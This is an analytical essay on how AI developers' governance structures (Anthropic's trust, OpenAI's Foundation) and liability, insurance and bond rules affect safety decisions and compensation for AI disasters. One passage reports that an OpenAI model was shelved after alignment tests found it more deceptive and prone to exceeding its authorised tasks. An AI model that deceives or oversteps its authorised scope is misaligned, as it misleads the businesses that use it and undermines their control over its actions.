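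The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that a federal appeals court let this designation stand, although a court in California had found a parallel one to be unconstitutional retaliation. Anthropic's decision to put a principle ahead of revenue therefore cost it more than the contract.

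An ordinary board could probably have made the same choice. The business judgment rule would have protected it, since a company might reasonably expect the refusal to attract staff and customers. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic all once banned military uses of their AI. All four later reversed course and sought defence partnerships. So companies without mission guardians, such as Google DeepMind and Meta, can also turn down military revenue, at least for a few years. The dispute was expensive, but Anthropic's revenue was still growing quickly in the autumn, so we don't know whether it would have refused if it had been short of money.

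The refusal was also narrower than it may sound. Krishan describes a reported link between Anthropic's technology and a missile strike that killed around 120 girls at a school in Minab, Iran. Amodei said he did not know how the military had used the system, but that such a use would not cross the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Sabina Nong, who gathered the evidence for the *AI Safety Index*, objects that the red lines cover types of use but not their effects on people.

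### Two delays in the autumn

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November.

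OpenAI probably lost some sales by shelving the model, but businesses don't want to pay for software that deceives them and exceeds its instructions. A company that cared only about profit might have made the same decision, so it is weak evidence about *s*, the weight on outside harm.

Anthropic's delay is a little harder to explain this way. At the end of November, Amodei announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. He said no incident had prompted the delay and that Anthropic wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). He considers six weeks a lot in a race where American developers are rarely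 more than a few months apart.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Anthropic's researchers kept working during the delay, so most of the progress continued. Lifland thinks the estimate is slightly too low.

Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop better ones, though for now this is only an experiment. Lifland expects the wait to matter more if the company continues it throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research. It would then delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks.

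These estimates measure how much later a dangerous model would arrive, but postponing its arrival was not Amodei's main reason for the delay. Six weeks of work that stopped a thief from copying the model could be very valuable even if the model arrived only two days later. The estimates are more useful as a check on the idea that losing six weeks of training gives everyone else six more weeks of safety.

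Amodei made the announcement eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading. At a company with ordinary voting rights and scattered shareholders, it might have drawn opposition from an activist fund. Anthropic's new shareholders could do very little, because the founders and the trust together control every board seat. But an ordinary company might have made the same decision, since companies often postpone products and better security also protects an asset that competitors would like to steal.

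### Did the trust or the Foundation decide anything?

As far as the public knows, neither the trust nor the Foundation made these decisions. Amodei wrote that "we" had decided on the training delay, and Jain explained why OpenAI had shelved its model. The trust's directors may have voted on the pause pledge or the Pentagon contract, and the Foundation's safety committee may have discussed GPT-6.1 Astra, but neither company has publicly described such a vote.

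A veto can affect decisions without being used, because an OpenAI executive who expects the committee to reject a model has a good reason not to propose releasing it. Outsiders would also see no vetoes if the committee never objected to anything, so the absence of visible vetoes is weak evidence either way.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* suggests where such a veto might matter. It advises OpenAI to stop its leaders from overriding the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body, and finds it unclear who at Google DeepMind could halt a model's release without the executives' agreement. OpenAI's Foundation at least gives that power to a committee outside the company's management, though nobody knows how willing the committee is to use it.

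Anthropic's trustees have a reason to avoid conflict with stockholders, who can end the trust with a large enough majority. Fried and Reiter call this power a "kill switch" and, in their summary for the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, predict that it will deter the trustees from acting as OpenAI's board did in 2023. This would make the trustees less likely to act rashly, but also more likely to be too timid.

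The best evidence that a structure works would be a case where the trust's directors or the Foundation stopped executives from doing something profitable. OpenAI's crisis in 2023 comes closest, but the board was trying to remove its chief executive rather than block a profitable plan, and it failed.

### Grading the developers

For its July 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute asked seven experts to grade nine developers on 37 indicators, using evidence up to 3 June. The table adds who chooses most of each company's directors. Overall scores are on a scale where an A is worth 4.

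| Developer | Who chooses most directors | Overall grade | Governance | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Long-Term Benefit Trust | C+ (2.66) | B | D+ |
| OpenAI | OpenAI Foundation | C (2.28) | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's two founders | C (2.01) | C− | D |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | D+ (1.32) | D+ | F |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Shareholders | D− (0.88) | F | F |
| Alibaba | A group of insiders nominates them | D− (0.87) | D− | F |
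| xAI | Elon Musk | F (0.65) | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng | F (0.47) | F | F |
| Mistral | Founders and investors | F (0.33) | F | F |

The two companies with mission guardians ranked first and second among the nine. A random ranking would have had a 1 in 36 chance of producing this result, so it probably isn't luck. But Anthropic's founders created a trust because they already worried about AI, so their values could explain its grade just as well.

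Google DeepMind's leaders also wanted an independent structure, but Google refused. Google DeepMind still scored only 0.27 below OpenAI. xAI, which also belongs to a company under founder control, scored 1.36 below Google DeepMind. Scores can therefore differ far more between developers under similar control than between those under different control. If anything, this suggests that the people in charge matter more than the structure, though three companies are too few to settle it.

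Statistical adjustments can't make the comparison reliable, because there are too few companies. Suppose we recorded just five yes-or-no facts about each developer, such as whether it is American, publishes its model weights, sells mainly to businesses, is over ten years old and had founders who worried about safety beforehand. These facts allow 32 combinations, so nine companies would leave at least 23 empty, and most companies would have no close match. In particular, no developer has both a trust like Anthropic's and founders who never cared about safety.

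Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, is cautious for a similar reason. He told Krishan that the top three might do well because they are American, or because they are the richest companies and have been at this the longest, but declined to guess which.

The index has other limits for this purpose. It leaves out Microsoft, the one leading American developer with ordinary shareholders and no controlling owner. Governance is one of its six domains, so a company may earn a better grade partly because reviewers like its structure. Ten of the 37 indicators concern sharing information, and a company can be open about a dangerous model. Grades also change when nobody new has gained the right to choose a company's directors, as when Meta rose from D to D+ and OpenAI fell from C+ to C between December 2025 and July 2026.

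The top companies' low grades may matter more than the ranking. No company scored above a D+ for existential safety, which concerns whether it could keep extremely capable AI under control. A trust or foundation may help a little, but not nearly enough to meet these reviewers' standards.

### Do money and talent pull these companies back?

Roberto Tallarita was the first to apply Hart and Zingales's idea of "amoral drift" to AI developers, in a *Harvard Business Review* article published soon after Altman's return. Hinks reports Tallarita's view that a company serious about its social purpose must limit the power of executives as well as investors. Even with those limits, Tallarita expected creative structures to struggle against the profit motive.

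*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* mostly blames "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who own shares and could also cripple the company by leaving. They own shares because a young company can't pay fully in cash for scarce researchers and enormous amounts of computing power, and banks are reluctant to lend to it.

This account fits the 2023 crisis very well and the weakened pledges fairly well. It fits the Pentagon dispute badly, because Anthropic had raised billions of dollars by then and still gave up the contract. OpenAI also didn't simply drift away from nonprofit control, since two attorneys general intervened to preserve it. Employees with shares don't all want the same thing. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice it was known for, and that they might threaten to leave if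 it abandoned that practice.

Someone who believes in amoral drift can reasonably reply that Anthropic made its sacrifices while investors were competing to give it money. A year of falling revenue would be a better test. But if we count every sacrifice as publicity and every retreat as drift, no evidence could count against the theory.

### Room to accept costs

Amodei instead describes a "Race to the Top". When someone chooses Anthropic over another company because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the company they turned down. He says that almost every time a few people have done this, the other company has become much more interested in the practice. He also says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. Amodei has an interest in presenting Anthropic this way, but the Pentagon dispute and the training delay are two public examples of the sacrifices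 he describes.

Anthropic's structure makes such choices easier than they would be at Microsoft, because Amodei doesn't need to persuade outside shareholders. However, most of this freedom now comes from the founders' votes, and Zuckerberg's votes give him the same freedom at Meta. The trust adds the possibility that its directors would dismiss Amodei if he stopped caring about safety, but this hasn't been tested.

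Many people think all of this falls far short. On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The centre's newsletter, *AISN #86* (2026), reported more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The statement accuses Anthropic of warning about AI that improves itself while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the pause commitments Anthropic dropped in February. Tegmark signed the statement although his own institute ranks Anthropic first, which is consistent because the top-ranked company can still fail to meet the standard.

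Amodei's best answer is that other companies would build powerful AI anyway, and that the danger depends heavily on how carefully companies build it. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, is frustrated that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that things will go well if everyone does their job. The critics have good grounds for saying that Anthropic broke with an earlier promise. But they are asking whether Anthropic is safe enough, and it could easily fall short of that while still being safer than it would be as an ordinary corporation.

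### When competitors keep going

Competition can make even a conscientious company behave like a careless one. Suppose delaying a model to make it safer would prevent $5 billion of expected harm to outsiders but cost the developer $2 billion in profit. The developer will delay if it gives a dollar of harm more than 0.4 times the weight of a dollar of profit. But suppose a rival would release an equally risky model in the meantime and win most of the customers, so that $4 billion of the harm would happen anyway. The delay would then prevent only $1 billion of harm for the same $2 billion in lost profit, and even a developer that weighed harm and profit equally (*s* = 1) would release the model without delay.

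In that situation a trust that raised *s* from 0.1 to 0.9 would change nothing. Fried and Reiter make a similar argument about the whole industry. They expect that if only one or two companies have mission guardians, others will rush into whatever profitable business those companies give up, leaving the public little better off. Tegmark sympathizes with people inside the laboratories, who he says "feel really trapped in this race".

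The same example can support Amodei's argument. If the rival copies the safer design because its own recruits and customers ask for it, the delay prevents $10 billion of harm, and an *s* of just over 0.2 is enough to justify it. Which case is closer to reality depends on how competitors respond, and in 2026 their responses were mixed. OpenAI agreed to let outside evaluators work inside the company a month after Anthropic did, but all four leading companies in the index backed away from pausing unilaterally.

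Lifland doubts that company structure or national rules can make the risk very small. He thinks that would take many years of slower development, far longer than America's lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, but he wants a law limiting how fast companies can use new models to build better ones.

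The law professors Fan and Nguyen want corporate law to require a safety committee on the board of every AI start-up. Such a rule would bind a company's competitors as well as the company. But a rule that covered only start-ups would not cover Google and Meta, and a committee that answered to the usual shareholders would face the same pressure as any other board.

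## Would an AI developer pay for a disaster it caused?

The largest AI developers could pay for most of the harm their products have done so far, but no company could pay for the worst disasters these developers warn about. A developer therefore has less reason than society to prevent those disasters.

A hypothetical developer could pay at most $1 trillion. Its next model has a 1 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm, and precautions costing $20 billion would cut that chance to 0.2 per cent.

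| $ billion | Without precautions | With precautions | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 100 | 20 | 80 |
| Expected payment by the developer | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The precautions are worth four times what they cost, but they save the developer only $8 billion. The developer has the same problem as the chemical storage company, on a larger scale. The threat of damages would justify the precautions only for a developer that could pay more than $2.5 trillion. Both dollar figures assume that victims always win in court. If they won one time in four, the developer would save only $2 billion.

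### What could victims collect?

A company's market value is a poor guide to what it could pay. *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company's shares opened at $111.50 on their first day of trading, which briefly valued it at more than $2 trillion. By the close they had lost 13 per cent, as Stan reports. A disaster could lower the price far more, because customers might leave and regulators might stop sales. The company could sell new shares to pay its victims, but only at the lower price.

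Anthropic held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments before it listed. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, expected the listing to raise that to well over $200 billion, or about a tenth of the peak market value. The company has few buildings or machines to sell because it mostly rents its computing power. It spent just $482 million on buildings and machines in the first half of 2026. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* describes a reported $36 billion deal in which a separate company would buy chips and lease them to Anthropic. Victims could not normally seize those chips, because Anthropic wouldn't own them.

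Other creditors would also want to be paid. In an American bankruptcy, secured lenders have first claim on the assets that back their loans. Victims usually share what is left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors, in proportion to what the company owes each of them.

Anthropic's suppliers could have very large claims against it. Of its roughly $900 billion in commitments, Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion by the end of 2030 and most of the rest between 2031 and 2045, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Tully counts $630 billion in infrastructure contracts, 70 per cent of which Anthropic cannot cancel. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. After a disaster, its revenue could therefore fall much faster than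 its bills. Suppliers probably couldn't claim the full amount, because they could rent the computers to somebody else.

Suppose a failed developer has $300 billion in assets, owes secured lenders $50 billion and owes suppliers $200 billion on long computing contracts. If it has done $200 billion of harm, victims and suppliers split the remaining $250 billion equally. The victims get $125 billion, although the company could have paid them in full if it had owed nothing else. If the harm is $10 trillion, the victims get about $245 billion, and they would get only about $5 billion more if the suppliers gave up their claims. Long computing contracts therefore reduce victims' compensation most in medium-sized disasters.

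Shareholders, however, can lose much more than victims collect. If a disaster made a $2 trillion company worthless, its owners would lose $2 trillion even if victims received only a tenth of that. Market value is therefore a better guide to what owners could lose than to what victims would receive. But owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so they have little financial reason to care whether a disaster does $10 trillion of harm or $20 trillion.

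### When limited liability matters

In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay authors $1.5 billion to settle a copyright case. One lawyer noted that this was less than 1 per cent of the company's valuation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reaches $1.5 Billion Author Copyright Settlement*. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not cover the whole amount. Limited liability made no difference, because the company could afford the rest without its shareholders' own money.

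The same bill would bankrupt a small start-up. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, which he takes to be the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could easily survive it. Start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere probably could not. Anthropic, worth about $60 billion in Trout's figures, might have survived by raising more money. By autumn 2026 it held six times that judgment in cash. A developer's ability to pay can change that much in eighteen months, and it could fall as quickly as it rose. A rich company's subsidiary might also be unable to pay.

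Some harms would cost more than any company could pay. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). Abolishing limited liability would not solve this, because a $10 trillion disaster would probably wipe out much of what shareholders own elsewhere, and after human extinction there would be nobody to compensate.

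For the injuries people have sued over so far, collecting damages is probably easier than proving that the developer was careless and that its chatbot caused the harm. The parents of a 16-year-old who took his own life after discussions with ChatGPT sued OpenAI, according to Asianet Newsable. Other lawsuits allege that ChatGPT played a role in violence, according to Shopifreaks' *OpenAI is backing an Illinois bill that would shield AI companies* (2026). OpenAI has raised tens of billions of dollars, so it could pay ordinary damages.

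People who use dynamite or keep a tiger must pay for the injuries that result even if they took reasonable care, a rule called strict liability. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil argues for treating the development of frontier AI in much the same way. Victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless, but they would still have to show that the AI caused their injury, which could be difficult if a customer had modified the model or a criminal had used it.

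### Insurance and bonds

Trout thinks existing insurance probably covers most small AI accidents. It almost certainly excludes war-like acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure, and it caps the payout on each claim. Insurers have also been adding exclusions for AI. An insurance expert quoted by Asianet Newsable said the industry couldn't afford a single mistake by an AI provider that caused many losses at once. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

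OpenAI has considered setting aside investors' money for claims, or creating a "captive", an insurer owned by the company it insures. Either could keep some money safe for victims but would bring in little from outside the company.

A law requiring developers to buy insurance would probably help most with small developers, as it did with small oil drillers in Texas. An extra $20 billion of cover would barely affect the developer in the example, because the precautions would reduce expected payouts by only another $0.16 billion.

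Trout still favours compulsory insurance for catastrophes, for a different reason. He doubts that Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash. He thinks the race for customers distorts their decisions more than a lack of assets does. An insurer that covered all the leading developers could make each of them meet the same safety standards, so none would lose customers by being careful. He would prefer the developers to own this insurer jointly. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he may have an interest in such a law.

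Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. It took about 20 years to mature, and insurers never developed a way to check their customers' security well enough to discipline them, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*. Insurers know even less about AI catastrophes, which have no record of past claims.

A government could also require a developer to deposit money, called a bond, before releasing a model. Suppliers and lenders couldn't claim the bond if the law reserved it for victims. But a developer can't deposit more than it can raise, and large bonds would keep out smaller competitors.

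### Making parents and investors pay

Making parent companies liable would stop Alphabet or SpaceX from using a subsidiary to avoid paying for an AI accident. Making all investors liable too would bring in more money. Suppose Anthropic caused $500 billion of harm but could pay only $200 billion. Under Hansmann and Kraakman's proportional rule, Amazon would owe about $44 billion of the shortfall for its 14.6 per cent stake, and Google about $40 billion for its 13.4 per cent.

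One objection is that Amazon and Google have almost no votes at Anthropic, so they would be paying for decisions they couldn't control. They could demand safety conditions before investing, but they might also demand votes, which would weaken the founders' and the trust's control.

### The nuclear model

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 requires the operators of American nuclear power plants to carry private insurance. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all the operators contribute, up to a limit. Each operator therefore has a reason to worry about safety at the others' plants.

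Trout's *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) proposes a similar system for AI. The developer alone would be liable for a catastrophe, whether or not it had been careless. This would simplify lawsuits and make the risk easier to insure. The law would cap the damages. Trout argues that a cap does little harm if it is well above what the company has and insurance covers the difference, because a company can't pay more than it has even without a cap.

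This is a reasonable argument for a start-up worth $5 billion, but not for one of today's largest developers. Insurers could not cover a cap well above $1 trillion. If Congress instead set the cap at the $20 billion they might cover, our developer's saving from the precautions would fall from $8 billion to $0.16 billion, and the largest companies would be less careful.

Trout's 2025 paper also mentions that the government could insure what private insurers can't and charge according to the risk. In the example, with a 1 per cent chance of disaster, a fair premium for the $9 trillion of uninsured harm would be $90 billion. Taking the precautions would reduce it to $18 billion, so the developer would take them. But somebody has to estimate the risk, and experts disagree widely about the chance of an AI catastrophe.

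### Punishing near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes charging developers for disasters before they happen. When an AI system causes a smaller accident, a court would add punitive damages for the much larger harm the same conduct could have caused.

Suppose the developer's carelessness also creates a 50 per cent chance of a $1 billion accident, and the precautions would cut that to 10 per cent. A court would have to add $180 billion to the damages for this smaller accident to charge the developer for the $90 billion of expected harm that it could never pay for after a disaster. The precautions would then save the developer an extra $72 billion in expected payments.

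An award 180 times the actual damage would require a change in the law, because American courts greatly limit punitive damages. It would also bankrupt most developers, so Weil combines the idea with compulsory insurance requirements that increase with a model's dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

A developer might also learn to prevent small accidents without making a disaster less likely. It would then escape the punitive damages, and the public would lose an early warning. In a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil accepts that this could happen. He wants courts to impose the largest punitive damages for the types of accident that developers can't prevent without also making a disaster less likely. That makes sense in principle, but a judge would have to estimate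 how preventing a type of accident affects the risk of a disaster that has never happened.

### Bills and lawsuits

Ordinary negligence rules currently govern most AI injuries in the United States, and legislators disagree about whether to make developers more or less liable. An Illinois bill introduced in February 2026, SB 3444, would protect developers of the most powerful models from liability for "critical harms", which include the death or serious injury of at least 100 people and property damage of at least $1 billion. A developer would qualify if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly and had published safety and transparency reports. The protection would end if overlapping federal rules took effect, according to BillTrack50.

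OpenAI supported the bill. Anthropic opposed it, and one of its officials called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card", according to Fortune (2026). The bill would at least reward developers for publishing their safety plans. But under the bill, a merely careless developer could owe $900 million for $900 million of property damage and nothing for $2 billion. This would make the judgment-proof problem worse, because even a company that could pay for a large disaster wouldn't have to.

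In July 2026 Illinois enacted a different law, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). If an auditor found that a developer had ignored its own safety rules, the finding might help victims prove negligence.

Congress could change the rules nationwide. A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, but it would also override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Whether the bill helped victims would depend on which state claims survived. Democrats won both chambers in November and are preparing bills on testing and company liability (EconoTimes, 2026, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*).

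Some campaigners want courts to act before an accident happens. In November, EconoTimes reported that nonprofits in California had asked a court to bar five groups of developers from building or deploying more capable systems. The case will be hard to win because the nonprofits must persuade a judge to act on a danger that most courts have never considered. But a ban wouldn't depend on whether the developers could afford to pay for a disaster, because it would aim to prevent one.
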